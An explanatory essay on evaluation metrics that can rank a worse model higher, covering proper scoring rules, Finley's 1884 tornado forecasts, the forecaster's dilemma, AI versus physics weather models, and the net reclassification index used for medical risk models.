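# When a Better Model Gets a Worse Score: Non-Monotone Evaluation Metrics

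## What counts as a better model, and when a score respects it

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns a model's answers on a test into a number, so that people can compare models. A model here is anything that makes predictions or gives answers, such as a weather forecaster, a panel of experts, a formula for medical risk, or an AI system. Organisers of forecasting tournaments use metrics to pick a winner, and developers use them to choose which version of a neural network to keep.

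A better model usually gets a better score, but under some metrics the worse of two models can score better because of the formula itself, even when it is applied correctly. Such a case is a reversal. A metric is monotone if the score never worsens when the model improves, and non-monotone if it sometimes does. The problem arose over American tornado forecasts in 1884 and persists in AI benchmarks. Whether a metric is monotone depends on what "improves" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

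### Three senses of "better"

The least disputable sense of "better" is item-by-item dominance, where one model does at least as well as another on every test item and better on at least one. Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022) build on this in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, defining a metric as monotone if correcting any one misclassified item always improves the score. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, meets this definition, but confusion entropy, which reflects both the number of errors and how scattered they are, does not. Suppose a test has 50 items in each of two classes. A classifier that gets all 100 wrong has a confusion entropy of 1.00, where lower is better. Correcting ten of its answers in each class worsens its confusion entropy to 1.06.

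A metric can pass that test and still fail a closely related one. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, requires that adding a correctly classified item never lower the score, and shows that weighted F1 violates this requirement. The F1 of a class combines precision (how many of the items the system put in the class belong there) with recall (how many of the class's items it found). Weighted F1 averages these class scores in proportion to class size. For example, a filter that sees 100 ordinary messages and 2 fraudulent ones, catches both frauds and wrongly flags 20 ordinary messages has a weighted F1 of 0.875. If a third fraudulent message is added and the filter catches it too, weighted F1 drops to 0.870, because the new message gives more weight to the fraud class, which has the lower F1. This problem affects comparisons between test sets with different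 class proportions, but not comparisons between classifiers on the same items.

Dominance rarely decides between two serious models, since each usually gets some items right that the other gets wrong. Probability forecasts can be compared more finely, by how close they are to the true probabilities. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 75% is better than one of 90%, whether or not it rains. Statisticians call a score that is monotone in this sense order-sensitive. But nobody observes true probabilities outside simulations and games of chance, so we can usually reason about this kind of improvement but not measure it.

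The remaining sense of "better" needs only forecasts and outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities agree with frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is calibrated. Another who says 90% on half the days and 10% on the others, and is right about those frequencies, is also calibrated and far more informative. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) therefore describes the goal of probabilistic forecasting as making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

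A metric can be monotone in one of these senses and not in another because each sense depends on different facts. Dominance depends on the observed outcomes, closeness on the true probabilities of those outcomes, and informativeness on how well a calibrated forecaster can distinguish one day from another.

### Scoring rules and propriety

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the observed outcome into a number. Two rules are used most in practice. In both, q is the forecast probability of an event, and the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not.

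- The Brier score is (q − y)², averaged over events. Lower is better.
- The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened: ln q if the event happens, ln(1 − q) if not. Higher is better, and a forecast of zero for something that then happens scores minus infinity.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The property he sought is now called propriety. A rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other forecast gives a worse one.

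A line of algebra shows that the Brier score qualifies. If the true chance is p, the expected score of a forecast q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Aldous (2019) points out in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* that the term p(1 − p), the randomness that no forecaster can remove, is the same for every contestant. The rest is the squared distance between forecast and truth, which is zero only for an honest and correct forecast.

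Many reasonable-looking rules lack the property. The simplest is the linear score, which is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If the true chance of an event is 0.7, an honest forecaster scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while one who claims certainty that it will happen scores 0.70. For a true chance p and a forecast q, the expected score is (1 − p) + q(2p − 1). This is a straight line in q, so the forecast with the best expected score is 1 whenever p is above one half. The teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) sets the same result as an exercise, using the absolute error |y − q|. Squaring the error corrects the ranking, because the honest forecast then has an expected error of 0.21 and the certain one 0.30.

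Impropriety matters even if no one tries to game the score. If one AI system correctly reports a probability of 0.7 and another always rounds up to certainty, the linear score ranks the second system higher. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) makes this point about a gambling score for earthquake forecasts, which is proper only in a special case. In other cases, a forecast that is systematically too high or too low can have a better expected score than the true probability.

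For yes-or-no events, Gneiting and Raftery show that any strictly proper score improves as the forecast gives more probability to what happened, so it is monotone under dominance. It is also monotone for closeness among forecasts on the same side of the true probability. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.8 has a better expected score than 0.9 under every regular proper score, which *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) derives as part of a more general result. Among calibrated forecasters, the expected score depends only on how much information the forecasts carry, as *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) notes. In the rain example, the constant 50% forecast has a Brier score of 0.25, and the more informative colleague has a score of 0.09.

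With three or more possible outcomes, the guarantee under dominance no longer holds. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) imagines a football match that Brazil wins. One entrant gave Brazil a 55% chance of winning, 45% of drawing and 0% of losing; another gave 50%, 30% and 20%. The 55% forecast put more probability on the actual result, yet its Brier score is worse, 0.20 against 0.19 (MacKay halves the sum of squares over the three outcomes), because it put all its remaining probability on the draw. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the actual result, so the 55% forecast scores better.

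If "better" means giving the right class the highest probability, the logarithmic score can also favour the worse forecast. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) discusses a three-class case in which both the logarithmic and Brier scores favour a wrong classification over a right one. When the second class is the true one, a forecast of 51%, 49% and 0 has a Brier score of 0.520 (without the halving). A forecast that barely picks the right class, giving it 34% and the others 33% each, scores worse, at 0.653. That order is correct if forecasts are judged by the probability they give the true class, 49% against 34%, but backwards if someone will act on the top answer. Adding a fixed penalty for a wrong top answer corrects the order. For the Brier score with three classes, any penalty above one sixth is enough, and the rule stays strictly proper as long as it breaks ties consistently,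 but a larger penalty makes the metric closer to a count of errors.

### Where proper rules disagree

Propriety guarantees that the true probabilities get the best expected score. It does not determine how two imperfect forecasts rank, and in practice all forecasts are imperfect. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1, and one model predicts 0.01 while another predicts 0.2.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) |
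|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (the truth) | 0.0900 | −0.325 |
| 0.01 | 0.0981 | −0.470 |
| 0.20 | 0.1000 | −0.362 |

The forecast of 0.01 scores slightly better than 0.2 under the Brier score but much worse under the logarithmic score, and more data will not remove the disagreement. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves more generally that when two forecasts are equally far above and below the true probability, the logarithmic score ranks the one nearer 50% higher, while the Brier score ranks them equally. The spherical score, a third proper rule, ranks the one farther from 50% higher.

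So "closer to the truth" is ambiguous. Every proper rule has its own measure of distance, the expected shortfall from the score of the true forecast, and always ranks forecasts correctly by that measure. Only plain distance narrows the choice of rule. Fissler and Ziegel (2017) prove in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* that for a forecast of a single number, at most one score, up to rescaling, can rank by plain distance on both sides of the truth. For the probability of a yes-or-no event, that is the Brier score.

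However, a user may care about something other than plain distance. For example, people might each evacuate once a forecast passes a threshold that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be for them. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by the statistician Mark Schervish, which shows that a proper score for a yes-or-no event amounts to a weighted total of such people's losses. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is very large near 0 and 1. When the true chance is 0.1, a forecast of 0.01 misleads everyone with a threshold between 0.01 and 0.1, and the logarithmic score weights their losses heavily. That emphasis seems right for rare disasters but may not be for everyday events. Waghmare and Ziegel regard the disagreement between scoring rules as unavoidable and conclude that evaluators must choose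 the rule to suit the application.

How much this matters with real forecasters is less clear. Earlier studies had mostly found that the popular rules give similar rankings. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared ten people who all forecast the same 21 world events and found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the Brier and logarithmic orders. One forecaster, who had made some extreme forecasts that turned out wrong, came third by Brier and last by the logarithmic score. The correlation is weak evidence because the group was small and several scores were close together, but the table shows the mechanism behind that forecaster's drop.

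The choice also matters in training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model with a reward of one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with chance p of being correct earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so answers more likely to be correct always have a higher expected reward. This is no longer true if the logarithmic score replaces the Brier penalty. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0, while an honest answer with an even chance of being correct earns 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. Unless the model can find an answer with a chance above about 65%, it earns more by giving a deliberately wrong one. Rewarding correctness is sound, and the logarithmic score is strictly proper, but their sum can rank a less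 accurate model higher. The model trained with the Brier version answered 62.1% of a set of multi-step questions correctly, against 63.0% for a model trained on correctness alone, and its stated confidence was much closer to its actual success rate.

### Reversals by luck

Under any scoring rule, a model with a better expected score can still lose by chance on a finite test. For example, say 20 independent events each have a 0.7 chance of happening, and one forecaster says 0.7 every time while another says 0.8. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the second forecaster does better by 0.05 on each event that happens (0.04 against 0.09) and worse by 0.15 on each that doesn't (0.64 against 0.49). The second forecaster therefore wins if more than 15 events happen, which has a probability of about 24%, and ties if exactly 15 happen, which has a probability of about 18%. The first forecaster,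 who gives the true probabilities, wins only about 58% of the time.

It takes many questions to identify the better forecaster because a modest error adds little to the expected penalty. MacKay considers events with a 50% chance and a forecaster who is off by ten percentage points. The error adds an expected penalty of 0.01 per question, while the luck on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1. Luck averages out only with the square root of the number of questions, so this forecaster still has about a 16% chance of beating the true probabilities over 100 questions, and about 2% over 400. Luck has a similar effect when both forecasters are imperfect. In Aldous's simulated tournaments of 100 questions, a forecaster with a typical error of 10 points beat one with a typical error of 15 points 78% of the time. In a large field, finishing first is even weaker evidence of being the best.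 The number of past forecasts needed to identify the perfect system also differs between proper scoring rules, and *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) treats that as a reason for choosing between them.

More data makes a reversal less likely if it is due to luck, but more likely if the score favors the worse model in expectation. Under the linear score, for example, a forecaster who claims certainty about events that have a 0.7 chance of happening beats an honest forecaster about 95% of the time over 20 events, and almost always over 100.

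A reversal that persists with unlimited data must come from how the score is constructed, and it can enter in five places. The rule for scoring a single item may be improper, or it may be proper but monotone in the wrong sense for the purpose. The choice of items may favour the weaker model, for instance by omitting cases where the stronger one excels. The answer key may contain errors, so that a correct answer loses a point. The formula that combines the items into one score may let a gain on one item reduce the total. Finally, if the score depends on comparison with other models, a model's rank can change depending on which others are included.

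## Percentage correct and rare events: Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began forecasting tornadoes. He studied the weather maps, usually twice a day, and declared conditions in each of 18 districts favourable or unfavourable for a tornado. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools three months of results into one table.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
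|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley measured success by the percentage of forecasts that came true, which was 96.6% over the whole table (28 + 2,680 out of 2,803). Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a person who never forecast a tornado would have scored 98.2%.

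This is a reversal, because Finley's forecasts carried information, unlike the constant forecast. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's warnings but only 0.9% of the forecasts of no tornado. Percentage correct ranks the constant forecast first because it counts every error the same. A warning therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of a tornado is above one half, and few tornado forecasts can justify a probability that high. Withdrawing all of Finley's warnings would lose 28 correct forecasts and gain 72. The same arithmetic applies to any rare event, including harmful behaviour that a detector is meant to find in an AI system.

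Percentage correct would be the right measure if a missed tornado and a false alarm did equal harm. Otherwise the value of the warnings depends on the ratio of those harms. With 28 hits and 72 false alarms, Finley's warnings were worth issuing if each hit prevented more than about 2.6 times the harm a false alarm caused. Tornado warnings seem likely to meet that condition, but the army weighed the harms differently. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, General William B. Hazen ended the forecasts in 1887 because he believed they would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes. The first official tornado forecast came only in 1948, at an air base in Oklahoma that a tornado had struck five days earlier.

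### Gilbert's measure and its successors

Gilbert thought Finley's mistake was to treat forecasts of tornadoes and of no tornado as equally difficult. Gilbert first left out the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado and divided the hits by all occasions on which a tornado was forecast or occurred: 28/(28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228. But he saw that this ratio tends to be higher where tornadoes are common, because luck produces more hits there. His second measure, the "ratio of success", therefore subtracts the hits expected by luck. If Finley had issued his 100 warnings at random, about 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 would have been hits. Subtracting 1.8 from the numerator and denominator gives Finley a score of 26.2/121.2 = 0.216, while someone who never forecasts a tornado scores zero.

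Two more proposals soon followed. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which he had raised a false alarm, which gives 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle adjusted percentage correct for chance. Random forecasts with the same number of warnings would have been right about 2,656 times. Finley was right 2,708 times, about 52 more out of a possible 147 more, for a score of 0.355. Murphy found that later meteorologists reinvented several of these measures without knowing the originals, and Doolittle's is now named after Paul Heidke, who published it in 1926.

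Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, devised a test of such measures. Suppose Finley had tossed a coin before each warning and issued it only on heads. That throws away information, so the score should get worse. The table shows the effect of randomly removing about half the warnings, which leaves 14 hits and 37 false alarms.

| Measure | Finley | Half the warnings dropped at random | Never forecasting a tornado |
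|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 96.6% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Gilbert's ratio of success | 0.216 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Peirce's score | 0.523 | 0.261 | 0 |
| Doolittle's (Heidke) score | 0.355 | 0.261 | 0 |

Percentage correct rises as the forecasts get worse, and the other three measures fall, but each of those also has faults. False alarms barely affect Peirce's score when the event is rare. An extra hit adds 1/51 and an extra false alarm subtracts only 1/2,752, so one hit offsets nearly 54 false alarms. If Finley had issued 500 more warnings and caught 12 more tornadoes with them, Peirce's score would have risen to 0.581, even though 560 of the 600 warnings would have been false. Gilbert's ratio of success would have dropped to 0.048. Which of the two is right depends on how many false alarms people will accept to catch one more tornado, which neither formula takes into account.

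Doolittle's score is unreliable for comparing forecasters in different places because it depends on how common tornadoes are. In a region with ten times as many tornadoes, a forecaster who caught the same share of them as Finley, and raised false alarms on the same share of occasions without a tornado, would score 0.60 instead of Finley's 0.36. A somewhat less able forecaster in that region would therefore outrank Finley. Doolittle himself had little faith in the measure, and wrote that removing chance from such mixed percentages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

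The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen went further and argued that no single number could express the worth of a set of forecasts. One reason to agree is that a two-by-two table with a fixed total contains three independent numbers, which any single score must reduce to one. Murphy notes that a forecast can score better while becoming less valuable to its users if the measure leaves out some of that information.

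### Judging forecasters only after a disaster

Scoring only the 51 occasions when a tornado occurred keeps the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado from dominating the result, but it ignores false alarms. Finley was right on 55% of those 51 occasions. A person who forecast a tornado in every district every day would have been right on all 51, but on only 1.8% of occasions overall.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named the problem that this creates in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, forecasters can look good by always predicting calamity, and an honest forecaster has to choose between accuracy and a good reputation. Checking forecasts this way is common in public life. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers attributed superior foresight to economists who had predicted it. After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 killed 309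 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in a case about their failure to warn the public. The scientists won their appeal.

Probability forecasts do not escape the problem, even under a proper score. Suppose an evaluator multiplies the Brier score by a weight a when the event happens and by b when it does not. If the true chance is p, a forecast of q has the expected score

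ap(1 − q)² + b(1 − p)q²,

which is lowest (best) at q = ap/(ap + b(1 − p)). With equal weights the best forecast is p. If cases where the event happens count ten times as much as the others, the best forecast for a 10% chance is 53%. If the others do not count at all, b is zero and the best forecast is 100%, however unlikely the event.

The argument extends to any proper score and to quantities such as rainfall or inflation. Let g(y) be the true probability density of the outcome y, and let w(y) be the weight. The expected weighted score is the average of w(y) times the score over g(y). Up to a constant factor, this equals the expected unweighted score when the true density is proportional to w(y)g(y). Since the original score is proper, the best forecast is the density proportional to w(y)g(y). Lerch and colleagues credit the result to Gneiting and Ranjan. Evaluating only the extreme cases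 amounts to setting w(y) to 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, so forecasters get the best expected score by forecasting as though the extreme were certain.

### How large the effect is

Lerch and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with 10,000 cases. Each outcome was the sum of a signal, with a variance of one third, and noise, with a variance of two thirds. The first forecaster knew the signal and gave the correct distribution of outcomes around it. The second ignored the signal and always gave the overall distribution. The third, the "extremist", knew the signal but added 2.5 to every forecast, a large exaggeration given that the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1.

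They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, a proper score for forecasts of quantities, where lower is better. It is the sum, over every possible threshold z, of the Brier score for the question "will the outcome exceed z?"

| Forecaster | All cases | Only the highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the signal | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Ignores the signal | 0.57 | 1.48 |
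| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist scores worst by a wide margin over all cases but best when only the extreme outcomes are counted, because very high outcomes usually come more from noise than from signal. The top 5% of outcomes average about 2.1, but the signal behind them averages only about 0.7, so in those cases an honest forecast falls short by about 1.4 and the extremist overshoots by about 1.1. When the researchers made the signal strong enough, the reversal disappeared. The dilemma is therefore worst for events that are hardest to predict, such as earthquakes and recessions.

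Their case study used real forecasts of American economic growth and inflation for each quarter from 1985 to mid-2011. It compared four statistical models, including a simple one that assumed constant volatility and a flexible one that let its parameters and volatility change over time. Over all quarters, the flexible model was the best of the four for both variables, whether it forecast the current quarter or a year ahead. For current-quarter inflation it scored 0.143, against 0.167 for the simple model (lower is better). The researchers then kept only the most extreme tenth of quarters, those with very low growth or very high inflation. On these quarters the flexible model did worse than the simple one in all four comparisons, scoring 0.236 against 0.214 for current-quarter inflation. A tenth of the period is only about ten quarters, and the gap for current-quarter growth was tiny (0.659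 against 0.654), so the new order could partly be luck. On the high-inflation quarters, all four models also appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which is stranger and harder to dismiss as luck.

Lerch and colleagues describe earlier work by Denrell and Fang that found a similar pattern among human forecasters. In the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists, those who did better on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

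### Putting the weight on the threshold

People who care about floods still need a score that emphasizes heavy rain. They can get one by weighting rainfall thresholds instead of outcomes. The continuous ranked probability score is a sum of Brier scores over thresholds, and a threshold-weighted version gives some of those thresholds more weight. An evaluator interested in rain above 30 mm can count only the questions "will it exceed 30 mm?", "will it exceed 31 mm?" and so on. Every day stays in the test, so a forecaster who gives a high probability of heavy rain on a day that turns out dry gets a worse score. The weighted score is proper because each Brier score is proper, and a sum of proper scores with fixed positive weights is also proper.

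When the score was restricted to thresholds above the 95th percentile, the flexible model in the economic study again did better in most comparisons. In the simulation, the extremist returned to last place, scoring 0.575 against 0.018 for the forecaster who knew the signal. But the forecaster who ignored the signal scored 0.019, almost the same as the one who knew it. Few observations fall above a very high threshold, so there is little evidence for distinguishing two forecasters.

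With too little data, a weighted score can even favour a forecaster who never predicts the event, like the one Finley's critics described. If no outcome in the sample exceeds the threshold, the best score goes to whoever gave extremes the lowest probability. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 from a distribution prone to extremes and compared two forecasts, one of which understated the extremes more. As they raised the threshold, statistical tests favoured the worse forecast more and more often. They concluded that weighted scores generally have little advantage over ordinary ones for detecting which forecaster is better. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that they do help when the evaluator cares about only one region, since a forecast may be good there and poor elsewhere. Both points seem right, because a weighted score measures skill in only one region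 and needs more data to do so.

Forecasts that consist of a single number, such as tomorrow's temperature, were a harder case, and Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers one by splitting the squared error into a part for each side of a threshold. Both parts still reward a forecaster for stating the true mean, but they can penalize errors of the same size differently. The upper part gives a penalty of 1 when the forecast is one degree below the threshold and the outcome is one degree above it, and a penalty of 3 when the positions are reversed.

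That unevenness matters in a current dispute over whether AI weather models are worse than physics-based ones at forecasting extremes. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with the main physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. When they scored only the records that occurred, the physics model generally did better. Under the threshold-weighted squared error, it did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer ranges. The physics model missed fewer heat records than Aurora, one of the AI models (47% against 73%), but a larger share of its heat-record forecasts were false alarms (65% against 29%).

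Neither ranking shows which model is better. Scoring only observed records ignores the physics model's false alarms, while the threshold-weighted score penalises them heavily. That score also favours AI models trained to minimise squared error, because they learn to forecast the mean, whereas a run of the physics model is one possible course of the weather. When Biegert and colleagues separated information from calibration, they found that the models had roughly the same information about extremes, with one AI model somewhat behind.

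A cleaner comparison uses probability forecasts from both AI and physics models. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, comparing two AI systems with the European Centre's ensemble of 50 physics runs for heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the AI systems' Brier scores for record heat were 24% and 21% better than the ensemble's. When the forecasts were checked against weather stations instead of the centre's own analysis, the advantage shrank to 10% and 7%. When they were checked against an older reconstruction of the weather, the physics ensemble did better at some forecast times. This is good evidence for the AI systems on heat, though the size of their advantage depends on which temperature record is used.

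### Grouping by forecast

Evaluators can also study how a forecaster handles extremes by selecting cases according to the forecast, which Lerch and colleagues noted causes no bias. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, turned this into a method for evaluating forecasts of supermarket sales. Suppose half of a shop's products sell two a day on average and half sell four, and the forecaster knows which are which. Any product that happens to sell six in a day was under-forecast, and any product that sells none was over-forecast. A manager who groups products by sales will therefore find errors at both extremes, even though the forecasts match the products' true averages. If the manager groups them by forecast instead, the products with a forecast of four will sell four on average.

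This check tests only calibration, so to rank forecasters one still needs a proper score over all cases.

The figures of 28% and 0.9% come from Köppen, who had grouped Finley's forecasts in this way by 1893. Much of Finley's trouble came from having to say yes or no. Treated as certain, his forecasts have a Brier score of 0.034, worse than the 0.018 for never forecasting a tornado. Had he announced chances of 28% and 0.9% instead of yes and no, he would have scored 0.0153, better than the 0.0179 of someone who ignored the maps and gave the average chance of 1.8% every time. Both sets of probabilities rely on frequencies that nobody knew in advance.

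## Medical risk prediction: the net reclassification index

Doctors, unlike Finley, usually forecast in probabilities. The Framingham risk score, for example, estimates a person's chance of heart disease from facts such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. Researchers keep proposing new biological measurements, called biomarkers or markers, to add to such formulas, and they need a way to tell whether a new marker improves the formula.

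Researchers usually judged risk models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who later has the disease than to a random person who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. But once a model included the standard risk factors, adding even a marker strongly linked to the disease barely raised its AUC. *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker* (Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2008) cites a study of cardiovascular risk in women that added two predictors to a model, a parent's heart attack and a blood protein linked to inflammation. The AUC rose only from 0.805 to 0.808, yet about 30% of the women moved to a different risk category. Doctors often base treatment on these categories, so the changes could matter to patients.

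### Counting moves up and down

A move between categories can be a mistake, so Pencina and colleagues proposed subtracting the wrong moves from the right ones. They call a person who has the disease during follow-up an event, and anyone else a non-event. A better model should move events up and non-events down. The net reclassification index (NRI) is

(share of events moved up − share moved down) + (share of non-events moved down − share moved up).

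It runs from −2 to 2, and a positive value counts as an improvement.

Their example tested whether HDL, the "good" cholesterol, improved ten-year predictions of coronary heart disease. They divided 3,264 people into those with a predicted risk below 6%, from 6% to 20%, and above 20%. Of the 183 people who developed the disease, adding HDL moved 29 to a higher risk group and 7 to a lower one, a net gain of 0.120. Of the 3,081 who did not, 174 moved down and 173 moved up, which adds almost nothing. The NRI was 0.121 and highly significant, while the AUC rose from 0.762 to 0.774, which was not significant. HDL was a strong predictor in the fitted model, so in this case the NRI probably reflected a real improvement.

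The result depends on where the categories begin and end. In 2011, Pencina, D'Agostino and Steyerberg published a category-free version that counts every rise or fall in predicted risk, however small. Another solution, from the 2008 paper, is the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI), which takes the size of each change into account. It is the average rise in predicted risk among events minus the average rise among non-events. For HDL, the IDI was 0.009.

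### How overconfidence raises the index

Suppose a population consists of two groups of 100 people, one with a true risk of 10% and the other with a true risk of 90%. The old model predicts these risks exactly. A new model uses no extra information, and its predictions of 5% and 95% are too extreme. There are 100 events, 90 of them in the high-risk group. The new model raises the predicted risk for those 90 people and lowers it for the other 10, for a net gain of 0.8. Among the 100 people without events, it lowers the predicted risk for 90 and raises it for 10, for another 0.8.

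| Measure | True risks (10% and 90%) | Overconfident risks (5% and 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0900 | 0.0925 |
| Logarithmic score (higher is better) | −0.325 | −0.346 |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| IDI, compared with the other model | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| Category-free NRI, compared with the other model | −1.6 | +1.6 |

Both proper scores get worse, and the AUC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the risks. The NRI shows an improvement of 1.6 out of a possible 2. A hospital that replaced the overconfident model with the true one would see an NRI of −1.6.

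The reason lies in how the index treats a single move. Let r be the share of the population who have the event, and suppose the new model raises the stated risk of someone whose true risk is p. In a population of n people, the average effect on the NRI is

p/(rn) − (1 − p)/((1 − r)n) = (p − r)/(r(1 − r)n).

This is positive whenever p is above r, whatever risk the old model gave. A model can therefore improve its score by raising above-average risks and lowering below-average ones, even if the old model's risks were correct. The size of the exaggeration doesn't affect the score. Risks of 9.9% and 90.1% would also score 1.6 against the true risks, and a third model that gave 1% and 99% would score another 1.6 against the second model.

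The 2008 paper's reasoning goes wrong in an example where 100 people are moved from the 10–20% risk category to the one above 20%, and 25 of them then have the event. Pencina and colleagues consider this an improvement in placement for only those 25. But if the 100 are otherwise alike, each had a risk of about 25%, so all of them belong in the higher category.

The category-free index can rank models in a circle. Suppose only three people fall ill. Model A gave them risks of 50%, 60% and 70%, model B gave them 60%, 70% and 50%, and model C gave them 70%, 50% and 60%. If the models' predictions are identical for everyone else, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each with an NRI of one third.

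The IDI, like the linear score, rewards overconfident predictions. In the example, a model that predicted risks of 0% and 100% would have an IDI of 0.16 relative to a model that predicted the true risks.

Fixed categories do not solve the problem. Suppose doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 7%. That cut-off makes sense if missing a case does about 13 times as much harm as treating someone needlessly (93/7 = 13.3). Doctors using the true model would treat both groups, while those using the overconfident model would leave the low-risk group untreated, sparing 90 people needless treatment but missing 10 cases. Those 10 misses do as much harm as about 133 needless treatments, so switching to the overconfident model does more harm than good, yet the NRI for the switch is +0.8 with this single cut-off. With two categories, the NRI equals the change in Peirce's 1884 score, which also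 does not account for the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms.

### Useless markers on independent data

Hilden and Gerds (2014), in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*, used simulations and data from cancer patients to show that poorly calibrated models can look better under both the NRI and the IDI. In one simulation, they could get an apparent improvement over the model that had generated the data without adding any measured information. The AUC and the Brier score did not have this weakness.

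This can happen without deliberate exaggeration. Formulas fitted to small samples tend to be overconfident, because fitting captures some of the sample's chance variation along with the real patterns. The standard safeguard is to test a formula on people whose data weren't used to fit it. In *Net Reclassification Index*, Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013) tested whether that safeguard works for the NRI. They used a simulated population of 10,000 people with a baseline risk score, one useful marker and four markers that were pure noise. They fitted their models on 419 people and tested them on the other 9,581.

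| Change from the baseline model | Useful marker added | Four useless markers added |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | +0.034 | −0.012 |
| Category-free NRI | +0.690 | +0.129 |
| NRI with one cut-off, at 1% risk | +0.065 | +0.023 |

Every figure in the table was statistically significant. All three measures correctly indicated that the useful marker improved predictions. The useless markers made predictions worse, as the AUC showed, but both versions of the NRI indicated an improvement. When Pepe and colleagues repeated the exercise 100 times with new random samples, the category-free NRI was significantly positive in 62% of the tests and the two-category version in 82%. The change in AUC was never significantly positive.

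The fitted formulas suggest how this happened. Adding the useless markers raised the weight on the baseline score from 2.03 to 2.09, which spread the predicted risks slightly further apart, as in the worked example. It also lowered the formula's constant term. The predicted risk for a person with zeros for the baseline score and all four markers fell from 1.2% to just under the 1% cut-off. *Net risk reclassification p values*, which appears to use the same population, reports an event rate of 10.2%. Moving people below the 1% cut-off therefore counts as a gain on average as long as their true risk is under 10.2%, even if it is well above 1%.

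A larger test set does not remove the error, because it comes from the formula for the index. Pepe, Fan and colleagues (2015) found in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* that the index is likely to be positive for a useless marker even on a large test set. They also proved that it is positive in a theoretical case where an incorrect risk formula includes such a marker. Pepe and colleagues had already recommended in 2013 that researchers stop using the index. They accepted that many people find the AUC insensitive, but thought it was worse for a metric to be sensitive to improvements that do not exist.

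### The defence from calibration

Pencina and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. In their 2008 paper, they kept the AUC as the first criterion, called for category limits that doctors already used, and said it was essential to check that a new marker did not harm calibration. For the IDI, they suggested multiplying the predictions by the ratio of the observed event rate to the average predicted risk. That correction would leave the overconfident model above unchanged, because its average prediction of 50% equals the observed event rate. Comparing predicted with observed risk within each group would reveal the overconfidence, since only 90% of the people given a 95% forecast had the event.

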